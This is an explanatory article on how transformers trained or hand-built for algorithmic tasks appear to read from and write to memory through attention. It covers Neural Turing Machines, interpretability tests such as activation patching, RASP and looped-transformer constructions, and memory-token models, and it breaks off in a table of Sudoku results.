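# Read and write patterns in the attention of transformers trained on algorithmic tasks

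## Reading, writing and addressing in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, such as words, digits or symbols, and moves information between them through a mechanism called attention. Most current language models are transformers. Researchers also train much smaller ones on algorithmic tasks, such as copying a string, sorting a list, following variable assignments, updating registers or solving puzzles. These tasks have a known correct procedure, which usually needs memory. For example, a program that receives "x = 7, y = 2" and then the question "y?" stores two values under two names and later fetches one of them.

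The attention of a transformer trained on a task like this often resembles that program. Information collects at some position in the sequence, which researchers call a write, and a later step uses it, which they call a read. These terms may describe how the network computes its answer or only how its attention looks from outside, and a picture of the attention isn't enough to tell which. The terms come from an older kind of network that had a real memory, and they fit a transformer only loosely.

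### One attention head

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in the paper's base model. An attention layer then runs several attention heads in parallel. At each position, a head multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query represents the information to look for, the key is matched against queries, and the value is the information the head passes on from that position if its key matches a query.

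To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and applies the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

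The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the result $r_i$ is a weighted average of the values. For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write this as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ helps training. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with variance one, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and very large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish.

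If the last position in the four-token sequence "x=7", "y=2", "z=5", "y?" has scaled scores of 0, 4, 0 and 0, the weight on "y=2" is 54.6/57.6, or about 0.95, since $e^4$ is about 54.6. The other three positions get about 0.017 each. The head's result at "y?" is then almost exactly the value vector of "y=2". With four equal scores, each weight would be 0.25, and the answer might be hard to recover from the average of the four value vectors. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that averaging reduces resolution and gave each layer eight heads partly to offset this.

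*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this arithmetic as a content-addressable memory, in which the weights mark the addresses that match a request and the output averages what those addresses contain. An address is whatever feature the learned keys pick out, such as a register name or a variable name. It can also be a place in the sequence, because the network adds a positional encoding, a vector that depends only on the position, to each token's starting vector. Without this encoding, the network would have no information about order.

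Models that generate text from left to right also use a causal mask. Before the softmax, the mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. In the example, "x=7" can attend only to itself, with weight one whatever its query and key are. No position can use information from later positions, which constrains any account of memory in such a model.

The attention weights of one head on one input form a table called the attention map. Each row corresponds to a position that attends, and each column to a position that is attended to.

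### The residual stream

A head does not overwrite the vector at a position. It multiplies its result by an output matrix and adds the product to what was there. After the attention layer comes a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which transforms each position separately and adds its output too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the vectors after layer $\ell$ as a running sum, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

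$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ stands for the tokens' starting vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. It describes the stream as the channel that all layers use to communicate, and one that does no processing of its own. Because the MLP works on one position at a time, only attention can move information between positions.

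Their analysis also splits a head into two parts that work independently. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them and in what form it adds this to the destination. An attention map shows only the first part. Two heads with identical maps could therefore carry different information, such as the name of a register in one and its contents in the other, so a map that seems to show a head fetching a value could also come from a head fetching the register's name.

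### Networks with a separate memory

Reading and writing were literal operations in the network that Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) described in *Neural Turing Machines*. They connected a neural network, the controller, to a separate memory matrix in which each row is a location holding one vector. By analogy with a Turing machine they gave the name "heads" to the controller outputs that operate on this matrix. These are different objects from attention heads, although the arithmetic is close. At time $t$ a read head produces weights $w_t(i)$ over the locations, which sum to one, and returns

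$$r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\, M_t(i)$$

A write head produces weights as well, together with an erase vector $e_t$ and an add vector $a_t$, and changes every location by

$$M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i)\left[1 - w_t(i)\, e_t\right] + w_t(i)\, a_t$$

A location with weight zero does not change. Where the weight and the erase vector are both one, the new content replaces the old.

The machine has two ways of choosing locations. Content-based addressing compares a key vector with each row and applies a softmax to the similarities, much as attention does. Location-based addressing shifts the focus along the rows, regardless of their contents. Graves and colleagues gave arithmetic as a reason for the shift. A procedure that computes $x \times y$ has to work for any two numbers, so the variables need addresses that do not depend on their values. They granted that content-based addressing is more general, because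 a row can include information about its own location, but on some of their tasks the machine generalised only with shifts built in.

In a copying task, the network received a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and then had to reproduce it. During the input phase, the write weights focused sharply on one location after another. During the output phase, the read weights focused on the same locations in the same order, and the output vectors matched the input vectors. The network was trained on sequences of at most 20 vectors, but it copied a sequence of 120 almost correctly, with a few small errors and one duplicated vector that pushed the rest back a step. The matching read and write locations, together with the success on longer sequences, were good evidence that the network had learned a copying procedure.

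Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) developed the design into the Differentiable Neural Computer in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*. They compared the controller to a computer's processor and the matrix to its random-access memory. The new design recorded the order in which it had written to locations. It also tracked which locations were in use, so that it could free some of them. After training on random graphs, the network took in the connections of the central London Underground, wrote each to its own location and followed seven-step routes with an average accuracy of 98.8%. A simple decoder could recover the stored connection from each location. In *Differentiable neural computers*, a plain-language account of the work, Wayne and Graves (2016) cautioned that phrases such as "the controller can" are a way of speaking about the outcome of optimisation.

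A standard transformer has no such matrix. Vaswani and colleagues use the phrase "memory keys and values", but they mean the vectors that the encoder computes from the source sentence, which the decoder can read but not alter as it produces the translation. Attention matches the read equation almost exactly but has no equivalent of the write equation. A write head in a Neural Turing Machine chooses where to send content, whereas a position in a transformer can only pull content into itself. Transformers also have no erase operation, because layers only add. A layer can cancel earlier content by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues found hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads do this.

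The write weights in a Neural Turing Machine show where content goes because the designers built them to do so, whereas calling a transformer's attention pattern a write is a hypothesis about what the network learned, and it needs evidence.

### Where a transformer can keep state

One place a transformer can write to and read from is the set of token positions. Each position has its own residual stream, and a later layer can retrieve what an earlier layer wrote there. A two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied does this with ordinary tokens. Given the sequence A B C A B, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. A head in the second layer then attends from the final B to that position and raises the probability of C as the next token. Some designers add memory tokens, which are extra positions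 that have a learned starting vector, correspond to no input symbol, and may be used by the model as storage.

A transformer can also store state in particular directions within a residual stream. A vector of several hundred numbers has room for many items, and each head typically handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different layers can write different information to the same vector without interference. The information stays in its direction until some layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues compared these dimensions to memory or bandwidth, and argued that they must be in heavy demand because, halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Information carried this way at a single position needs no attention between positions, so it doesn't show up in an attention map.

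The remaining place is text that the model has already generated. Within a single pass, information that layer 5 adds to a stream is available only from layer 6 upwards, so the number of layers caps the number of successive writes and reads. Generated text removes this cap, because a model that writes "y is now 9" as an intermediate step receives those tokens back as input, starting from the first layer. Each step passes on only one token from a fixed vocabulary, but later positions can still attend to the internal vectors at earlier ones. A model that writes out its steps may be using both the tokens and the vectors.

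### The direction of a read

When one position attends to another, it receives information from it, so information flows in the opposite direction to attention. In the sequence "x=7", "y=2", [mem], "y?", where [mem] is a memory token, suppose that [mem] attends to "y=2" in the first layer. This is a write, because the value vector of "y=2" moves to the memory position. In the second layer, "y?" reads the stored information by attending to [mem]. On the attention maps, the write is a high weight in the row of [mem] and the column of "y=2", and the read is a high weight in the row of "y?" and the column of [mem]. The two steps need two layers because all positions in a layer compute their queries, keys and values from the layer's input, which doesn't yet include what that layer writes.

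*Memory Transformer* (Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues, 2020) sets out this convention, dividing the attention map of a model with memory tokens into four blocks. Input attending to input is an update, memory attending to input is a write, input attending to memory is a read, and memory attending to memory is a processing step. The paper does not describe these blocks consistently. The main text calls the write "memory to sequence attention", following the direction of attention, while the guide to the maps labels the same block "[sequence] to [memory]", following the flow of information. Some captions describe memory positions that attend to the input as reading from it, which is natural wording for any position that fetches information but reverses the label. The convention depends only on the roles of the two positions, so information entering the memory is a write and information leaving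 it is a read.

Elhage and colleagues use "read" and "write" in a second sense, in which every layer reads the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding its output. In this sense, a single head that moves "y=2" to [mem] reads at one position and writes at the other. This usage is convenient for describing how layers connect. But it applies to every layer in every transformer, trained or untrained, so reads and writes in this sense are not evidence that a model has learned to use a memory. "Projecting from" and "adding to" the residual stream describe the same operations without the ambiguity.

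### Three claims and four methods

A report that a transformer reads from and writes to a memory can contain three claims of rising strength.

- The pattern is visible. Attention weights or other internal quantities have the arrangement that a memory would produce.
- The model uses the pattern. Changing it changes the output.
- The pattern works as a memory. Changing it changes the output exactly as a memory account predicts, and does so on new inputs too.

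Attention maps provide evidence only about visibility. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call visualising attention "thoroughly insufficient" for drawing strong conclusions about how information flows through a network. They use an interventionist account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Researchers often use four methods to look for causal evidence, and the methods differ in how much they can establish.

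A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a quantity, such as the current value of register y, from a model's internal vectors. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain information about the quantity, but not that the model uses it.

Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. The decoder that recovered Underground connections from the Differentiable Neural Computer was a probe in this sense, though its designers had the advantage of already knowing which part of the network was the memory.

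Ablation removes or neutralises a component, for example by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the model performs. A drop in performance indicates that the model needed something from the component on those inputs.

Ablating a component does not show which of its contributions mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". A component may matter there because it carries information about the landmark, because it encodes that the text is in English, or because it marks the sentence as a statement about a place. Removing it would damage the prediction in each case.

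An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces one of a model's internal vectors with the one the model computes on a different, chosen input. The experimenter predicts how the output should change if the hypothesis is right, then checks whether it does.

When the vectors come from the second input "The Louvre is in", the two runs differ only in the landmark, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" points to the components that carry information about the landmark. The choice of second input determines what the experiment can detect.

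Path patching restricts an interchange intervention to one route between components, such as the route into a single head's keys. It can therefore separate a component's direct effect on another component from effects that pass through intermediaries.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching in a study of the language model GPT-2 small, where a route could end at a head's queries, keys or values. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extended it to hypotheses about any number of routes at once. Separating queries, keys and values is especially useful for questions about memory, since keys carry addresses and values carry contents.

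The register example shows what the memory claim demands. On "x=7", "y=2", "z=5", "y?" the correct answer is 2. Suppose that a head at the last position attends to "y=2" and that ablating the head ruins the answer. The pattern is then visible, and the model uses the head. If the head also fetches stored contents by register name, more specific predictions follow:

- Replace the value vector at "y=2" with the one from a run containing "y=9", and the answer should become 9.
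- Make the same replacement when the question is "x?", and the answer should remain 7.
- Exchange the keys of "x=7" and "y=2" but leave their values in place, and the question "y?" should now return 7.

A head that only signalled that a question had arrived could pass the ablation test but would fail these tests. The predictions assume that only this head carries the answer. If the model has a second route to the same information, its answer could stay the same when the first is changed. Barez and colleagues call the general standard causal abstraction. A high-level description of a network is correct if interventions on the description have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

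The claim should cover new inputs because patching results hold only for the kinds of prompt researchers tested, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. A network could handle three registers in a fixed order without using their names. Testing it on shuffled orders, unfamiliar combinations of names and values, and longer lists would reveal this, much as the 120-vector sequence tested the Neural Turing Machine's copying procedure.

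## Transformers built by hand to read and write

Building a transformer by hand can show what a read-write memory needs. The person who chooses every weight knows which vector holds an address and which holds a value, without having to infer either from an attention map.

### Finding one item among 100

Suppose that 100 positions each hold a value under an address of their own, and that a later position asks for one of the addresses. Its query scores $b$ against the matching key and 0 against the other 99. The right item then gets the weight

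$$\frac{e^b}{e^b + 99}$$

At $b = 5$, the match among 100 items receives 148.4/247.4, or 0.60, of the attention, so two fifths of the result comes from the wrong items. At $b = 10$, it receives 0.996. The score needed for a clean read rises only with the logarithm of the number of items, but the scores of a head with fixed weights don't rise to compensate, so a head that gives the match 0.996 among 100 items gives it only 0.69 among 10,000.

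A score of exactly 0 for every mismatch is also an idealisation. Two keys have a dot product of zero only if they are at right angles, and a 64-dimensional space can hold at most 64 keys that are all at right angles to one another. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, points out that lookup by attention is cleanest when keys are nearly at right angles and the attention is sparse, and that stored items otherwise interfere with one another.

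Many proofs avoid the leakage by assuming hard attention, in which the highest-scoring position gets all the weight. Softmax approaches this only as the gaps between scores grow without limit. When several positions tie for the highest score, averaging hard attention splits the weight evenly among them, and rightmost hard attention gives it all to the last one.

### Storing a second value under the same name

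Ties arise when a stored value changes. For example, a model might receive "x=3", "y=5", "x=7" and then a request for x. If a match scores 20 and a mismatch 0, the two assignments to x share the weight equally and the head returns their average, 5. Because x never had that value but y does, someone who saw only the answer might think the head had looked up y.

A recency term fixes this. Let each position add 3 to its score for every step along the sequence:

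| Position | Content | Match | Recency | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x=3 | 20 | 3 | 23 | 0.002 |
| 2 | y=5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | under 0.001 |
| 3 | x=7 | 20 | 9 | 29 | 0.998 |

The head now returns 6.99. The key and value for "x=3" are still in place, so "overwriting" here means only that the newest match takes precedence. An experimenter could test this by blocking attention to "x=7", which should bring back the answer 3. If the memory had really replaced its contents, there would be no 3 left to return.

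The fix fails on longer inputs, which tests on lists of three or four assignments would not reveal. After seven more assignments to other variables, the newest one, at position 10, scores 30 from recency alone, against 29 for "x=7". The newest assignment then receives about 70% of the attention weight, so the head returns mostly the value of the wrong variable. A higher match score only moves the failure to longer lists, and a smaller recency step lets old and new values blend again.

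### A programming language for attention

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) turned such constructions into a small programming language called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Its two central operations split an attention head into parts. *Select* compares every key with every query and returns a table of true and false entries, and *aggregate* averages the values at the selected positions. Operations on single positions correspond to the MLP. Compiling a program turns each aggregate into a head in a layer above everything it depends on, which gives an upper limit on the number of layers and heads the task needs.

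In RASP, looking up x by name in "x=3", "y=5", "x=7" also returns 5, the average of 3 and 7, because the selected positions count equally. A programmer can get 7 by first marking every assignment that has a later one to the same name, then selecting only unmarked matches. To receive the mark, "x=3" has to attend to "x=7", which is possible only because RASP describes an encoder, a transformer without a causal mask.

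Weiss and colleagues worked out the architecture for a program but not the numerical weights. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that produces these weights and places the program's intermediate sequences in the residual stream. Researchers use its output as test cases for interpretability methods. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for building transformers by hand from many papers, from doing arithmetic in feed-forward layers to routing data with attention.

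### A memory that replaces its contents

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose weights that make a transformer run programs contained in its input. The input sequence has three regions: commands, memory and a scratchpad for the current calculation. The transformer is looped, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly, taking its own output as the next input.

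Every position carries its index in binary, written with the numbers 1 and −1. With 128 positions, each index is a vector of seven numbers. The dot product of an index vector with itself is 7, and with any other index vector it is at most 5. The same vectors serve as pointers, so a scratchpad position that holds the vector for position 3 can attend to position 3.

Suppose that the scratchpad holds the value 9 and a pointer to position 3, which holds 5. A read takes one layer with one head:

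1. The scratchpad's query matches the key of position 3. It also matches the scratchpad's own key, which the head builds from the same pointer. Each gets half the weight, so the head returns the average, 7.
2. The feed-forward layer doubles this and subtracts the scratchpad's old value. The result is 14 − 9 = 5, the content of position 3.
3. A flag that marks scratchpad positions restricts the change to them.

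A write uses the same attention. Position 3 also gives half its weight to itself and half to the scratchpad, and obtains the average, 7. This time the flag lets only memory positions change, and the feed-forward layer subtracts the old memory value from twice the average, giving 14 − 5 = 9. The 9 fully replaces the 5 because the layer adds a correction that cancels the old content. The memory position attends to the scratchpad, so the write also follows the rule that a position can only pull information in.

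This read and this write have identical attention maps because they differ only in their feed-forward layers. The map alone shows that the two positions exchange information, but not which of them changed.

Each operation needs a width of order $\log n + d$, for $n$ positions and data vectors of length $d$. Softmax also gives some weight to other positions, which causes an error that hard attention avoids. Giannou and colleagues keep this error below $\epsilon$ by multiplying all scores by at least $\log(n^3/\epsilon)$, which is about 18 for 100 positions and an error of 0.01.

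They assembled these parts into a machine with a single instruction, which subtracts one stored number from another, stores the result, and jumps to a given line of the program if the result is zero or negative. With unlimited memory, this instruction can express any computation. Nine layers with two heads execute it, and the loop repeats them for every instruction, so a longer program needs more passes but no more layers. Giannou and colleagues caution that their way of choosing weights has nothing in common with how real language models are trained. Finding out what trained looped models do requires separate experiments.

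### A memory that only grows

To replace the content of position 3, a transformer must have position 3 attend to the scratchpad. In a model that generates text, the causal mask prevents this when the scratchpad comes after position 3, so the model can only append new content.

Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) built a memory on that basis in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*. Their transformer simulates a Word RAM, an idealised computer that can access any memory cell in one step and handles numbers in words of $w$ bits. The word length grows with the logarithm of the input length plus the running time. The transformer runs the simulation in a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. The program counter and the registers are also memory cells, so every change of state is a memory write.

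A write appends a block of $2w + 3$ tokens: an opening marker, a separator, $w$ address bits, another separator and $w$ value bits. With 4-bit words, storing 7 at address 2 takes 11 tokens, among them 0010 for the address and 0111 for the value. The transformer produces a block as follows:

1. At the marker that ends the previous instruction, it computes every address and value that it is about to write.
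2. At each later position, a head attends to the latest such marker and fetches these results together with the marker's position.
3. An MLP subtracts the marker's position from the current one, which gives the number of tokens since the marker, and picks the token that belongs there.

This uses one attention layer. The second step is needed because a fresh calculation in the middle of a block could read the half-written entry instead of the last complete one.

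A read recovers the latest value stored at a given address:

1. The query contains the $w$ bits of the address. Among all blocks whose address field matches, rightmost hard attention selects the last.
2. The head returns the position of that block, and an MLP adds a fixed offset to reach the value field.
3. In the next attention layer, $w$ heads fetch one bit each, and the sum of their outputs is the complete value.

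If no block matches, an MLP supplies the cell's initial value. Li and colleagues compare the procedure to an induction head, the type of head that completes A B C A B with C in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues. Both match a pattern, then fetch what follows it. Training does produce induction heads, although they match one token rather than a whole address, as the construction does.

The read takes two attention layers and on the order of $w$ heads, each with a width of order $w$, so the residual stream needs a width of order $w^2$. Li and colleagues argue that the number of heads must grow because, at constant precision, a few heads cannot gather $w$ separate bits in one step. Each head must also become wider, since it has to identify one exact position. They concede that specially designed positional encodings might pack several bits into one head. The growing width is a drawback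 for learning because a longer input needs parameters that no shorter input has trained.

A complete instruction uses two attention layers to load the program counter, four to load the operands and one to write the results, and an MLP does the arithmetic. For $t$ instructions, the chain of thought is on the order of $t \log t$ tokens long, or $t \log^2 t$ if the program multiplies or divides. Earlier constructions simulated a Turing machine, which has to move along its tape to reach a cell, and needed on the order of $t^2$ tokens.

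The assumption of rightmost hard attention matters because the alternative, a recency term like the one in the example with x and y, fails at fixed precision. Li and colleagues show why. The term has to rise by at least some fixed amount per position, or the difference would be lost to rounding, so its total grows in proportion to the length of the text. The score for a match grows only with the logarithm of that length, so in a long enough text recency outweighs the match, as it did at position 10.

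Precision that grows with the logarithm of the length avoids the clash. In a second construction, the model passes a vector as well as a token from each step to the next, and it stores an address $a$ in a code of only four numbers:

$$\phi(a) = \frac{(a,\ 1,\ -a,\ -1)}{\sqrt{2a^2 + 2}}$$

Two codes have a dot product of 1 if the addresses are equal. For different whole numbers up to $T$, the product falls short of 1 by at least $\delta = 1/\left(4(T^2+1)^2\right)$. The score of a stored entry at position $j$ is

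$$\phi(a)\cdot\phi(a_j) - \frac{\delta}{4(j+1)}$$

The last term favours later entries and never exceeds a quarter of $\delta$, so it can make the later of two matches score higher but cannot lift a mismatch above a match. At $T = 1000$, $\delta$ is about $2.5 \times 10^{-13}$, and the term differs by about $6 \times 10^{-20}$ between neighbouring entries near position 1000. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot represent a difference that small next to a score of 1. The width stays fixed in this version, but it is an open question whether an ordinary fixed-width transformer can do the same without the extra vectors.

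### Weights written by language models

Until recently, people designed such weights by hand or with a compiler. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (November 2026), Mehta, Singh and colleagues instead had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 set a small transformer's weights in code, without any training. Claude could measure accuracy on 200 examples and revise its design. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting, multiplication and edit distance, all 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples per task. The smallest perfect models had a median of 166 parameters.

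One hand-built transformer uses only a read mechanism to reverse the order of three words, turning "cat_dog_pig" into "pig_dog_cat". It has one head with hard attention and no MLP. Each position's key is its index, the query is the index of the character to copy next, and the attention score is the negative squared distance between them. A fresh session of Claude, given only a written description of each model, rebuilt a working version for all 13 tasks.

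The multiplication model uses softmax in an unusual way. The head gives almost all its weight to the multiplication sign, whose value is zero. The digits share the remaining weight, roughly one part in a trillion, and the sizes of their tiny weights encode the numbers. An attention map would show the head attending almost entirely to a symbol that contributes nothing. The model works only in double precision and breaks in single precision, which is more usual for neural networks.

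Networks written in this way also differ from trained ones in their weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) studied small game-playing networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote in a single reply. These networks are not transformers. Astra set about 4% of the weights in its network for the game Breakout, with a median size of 10, while reinforcement learning set nearly all the weights in a trained network, with a median of 0.08. Two language models translated the written network back into code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. The method did much worse when there was no program to translate. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same size.

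### What training finds on the same tasks

All these constructions show that a transformer can implement a read-write memory, though often only with hard attention or very fine precision. To test whether training produces such a memory, Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, using the sizes given by their RASP programs, and compared the learned attention with that of the programs.

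Nearly all the networks exceeded 99% accuracy, but only one, which counted how often each token occurs in a sequence with a start marker, clearly matched its program's attention pattern. A network that reversed sequences matched in part: the head in its second layer attended to the mirror-image position, as the program specified. The program's first layer finds the length of the sequence by attending evenly to all positions, but the trained head attended more to the last position.

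The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, but trained networks with one layer still averaged 99.0% accuracy, and 99.9% with a second head. Their attention was spread fairly evenly over the input. Weiss and colleagues concluded that the network had exploited the small alphabet by counting how often each symbol occurred. The output at every position can be computed from these counts without looking up individual items.

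In a further experiment, they rewarded three networks for matching the program's attention as well as for correct answers. The tasks were sorting, ordering tokens by frequency, and a two-stage counting problem. All three networks exceeded 99% accuracy, and their attention was close to the program's. Training can therefore reach the hand-written solution for sorting when it also rewards matching attention, but the one-layer networks rewarded only for correct output counted symbols instead.

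## What attention maps show

Researchers usually have no hand-written program to compare a trained transformer's attention with, so they search its attention maps for blocks and diagonals that resemble writing and reading, and name the heads after what they find. Memory tokens make the search easier because they give the supposed memory a fixed place in the map.

### Memory tokens in a translation model

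Burtsev and colleagues trained a transformer in the usual way to translate German into English, but put 10 or 20 memory tokens in front of each German sentence. The encoder processes the memory tokens and the sentence together, and the decoder attends to the encoder's output as it translates. The layers treat memory tokens like any other tokens, so any use the model makes of them is learned.

The researchers inspected the maps by eye. In many heads of the first encoder layers, memory positions attended to words, which is the pattern for a write. For example, several memory positions in one head of the third layer attended to "Technik", "Entwicklung" and "Intelligenz". The write pattern almost vanished in the deeper encoder layers, where attention among the memory positions became more common. Some reads appeared in the first encoder layers, but they were clearest in the middle layers of the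 decoder, where a word of the translation attended to a run of neighbouring memory tokens.

They also named patterns within the memory. They called a sharp diagonal, where each memory position attends to itself, storing, because adding a vector to itself strengthens it. They interpreted a blurred diagonal as merging neighbouring items, and attention from one block of memory tokens to another as copying. These names assume that the head passes vectors on roughly unchanged. A head whose value and output matrices reversed the sign of a vector would produce the same sharp diagonal while erasing the content.

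Burtsev and colleagues report a similar order of operations across training runs and memory sizes. But they show the maps for only one sentence, and they don't count the heads that show each pattern or define how strong a pattern has to be to qualify.

Their other evidence is a lesion test, in which they changed the number of memory tokens after training. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a human one:

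| Memory tokens in the test | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with 10 | 11.75 | 15.91 | 18.22 | 25.07 | 12.39 | 7.87 |
| Model trained with 20 | 3.87 | 8.58 | 9.75 | 14.51 | 25.58 | 7.51 |

Removing the first model's 10 memory tokens cut its score by more than half, and Burtsev and colleagues concluded that the tokens are critical for translation. But adding 20 more tokens lowered the score even more than removing all 10, although it took no storage away. The test therefore also measures how badly the model handles an unfamiliar layout, and the scores alone don't separate this effect from the loss of stored information.

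An ordinary transformer without memory tokens scored 24.65, so the translation task doesn't require them. The model came to depend on them because it had trained with them. A better test would keep all 10 positions but fill them with vectors from a different sentence. If the memory carries information about the sentence, the translation should change to reflect the other sentence, but if the model only needs 10 tokens in their usual places, the translation should stay the same.

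In a variant called MemBottleneck, Burtsev and colleagues blocked attention between words in the encoder, so that information could pass between words only through the memory. This forced the model to write to the memory and read from it, but the model still had to learn how to arrange the contents. In the first layer, one group of memory tokens attended to the first half of the sentence in reverse order, another to the second half in normal order, and a third to words scattered throughout the sentence. The decoder could also attend to the word positions, but it attended almost entirely to the memory. The small versions translated badly, scoring 11.20 BLEU with 10 memory tokens, compared with 19.01 for a small ordinary transformer. Burtsev and colleagues suspected that the deeper encoder was harder to train.

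### Memory passed between segments

*Recurrent Memory Transformer* (Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev, 2022) applied memory tokens to algorithmic tasks. Its model cuts a long sequence into segments and processes them one at a time. Each segment has a block of memory tokens at the front and another at the end. The causal mask lets the tokens in between attend to the front block but not to the end block, while the end block can attend to everything in the segment. After the last layer, the vectors in the end block become the starting vectors of both blocks in the next segment, and nothing else passes between segments.

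The tasks included copying a string, reversing it, and associative retrieval, in which the model receives four key-value pairs, then one of the keys, and must return its value. The main baseline was Transformer-XL, which caches the internal vectors of recent tokens and has no memory tokens.

When the whole sequence fitted into one segment, all models copied and reversed it perfectly. With six segments, Transformer-XL lost up to 0.2 in accuracy, and with nine it fell almost to the level of a model without memory. The Recurrent Memory Transformer remained more accurate than Transformer-XL, and it copied perfectly when 360 tokens of input and output were split into nine segments. With 60 memory tokens and segments of 120, its accuracy began to fall only beyond a total length of 720. On associative retrieval, it was slightly more accurate than Transformer-XL with up to four segments and less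 accurate with five.

These scores are better evidence of a memory than the attention maps are. To reproduce a random string from an earlier segment, a model needs information about it, and that information can arrive only through the memory vectors, so the vectors must hold the string in some form. The maps can suggest how the model arranges the string.

In the copying task, the memory tokens in the end block attended to the symbols along a diagonal, with the first memory token attending to the first symbol and so on. In the reversal task, the diagonal ran the other way. While producing the output, the model attended to the front block. When the sequence was split into many segments, the end block also attended to the front block, which Bulatov and colleagues interpreted as rewriting old content so that it would last longer.

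The architecture determines part of this pattern. New content can leave a segment only through the end block, so a model that solves the task must move symbols there somehow. Output positions must get symbols from earlier segments through the front block. Bulatov and colleagues call the two blocks write memory and read memory, names that describe how the blocks are connected before any training.

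The model learned the order in which it stores the contents. It could have reversed a string when writing or when reading, and it did so when writing. It also learned to rewrite the contents. The end block starts each segment with the same vectors as the front block, so the residual stream could preserve old content without attention between the blocks, in which case the maps would show no rewriting.

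In one reversal experiment, the model stored a segment of 12 symbols in six memory tokens and reached an accuracy of 1, compared with 0.8 for Transformer-XL with a memory of the same size. Each memory token must therefore hold information about two symbols on average. The attention map shows which symbols each token attended to, but not how the token's vector represents them separately. Bulatov and colleagues did not test this, but an experimenter could replace one memory vector with the vector from a run on a different string and see which output symbols change.

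Rodkin, Kuratov and colleagues (2024), in *Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer*, measured how much such a memory holds without looking at attention. They gave models a list of key-value pairs, asked for one value, and corrected the accuracy for lucky guesses. If there are $n$ pairs and $v$ possible values, and a share $\alpha$ of the answers is correct, the estimated number of stored pairs is

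$$k = n\,\frac{v\alpha - 1}{v - 1}$$

With 200 pairs, 16 possible values and half the answers correct, the formula gives about 93 stored pairs, and guesses account for the other 7 correct answers. It assumes the model has either stored a pair perfectly or lost it completely. By this measure, the Recurrent Memory Transformer stored fewer pairs than Rodkin and colleagues' own design, which adds a separate associative memory to each layer.

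They also observe that its memory tokens can serve as attention sinks. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing to retrieve must still put its attention somewhere, and a sink is a position that absorbs it. High attention to a memory token may therefore be a read, or the head may be retrieving nothing. A high total share of attention on memory tokens doesn't rule out a sink, but a diagonal like the one in the copying task is hard to explain as one, because a sink would draw attention from many positions to the same few columns.

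### A Sudoku solver that needs memory tokens

In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) trained a small transformer on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard puzzles with 17 to 24 given digits. The model applies a single layer with eight heads up to 18 times. After each pass, a router gives every token a probability of stopping, and the output is an average over the passes, weighted by these probabilities. The 81 cells and the memory tokens can all attend to one another. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

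Sapunov trained three models for each number of memory tokens:

| Memory tokens | Puzzles solved in each of three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3, 2.6, 2.7 |
| 4 | 55.5, 55.8, 5.4 |
| 8 | 56.6, 57.7, 57.9 |
| 16 | 57.7, 56.5, 56.6 |
| 32 | 57.4, 57.4, 54.4 |
| 64 | 56.7, 54.9, 4.5 |

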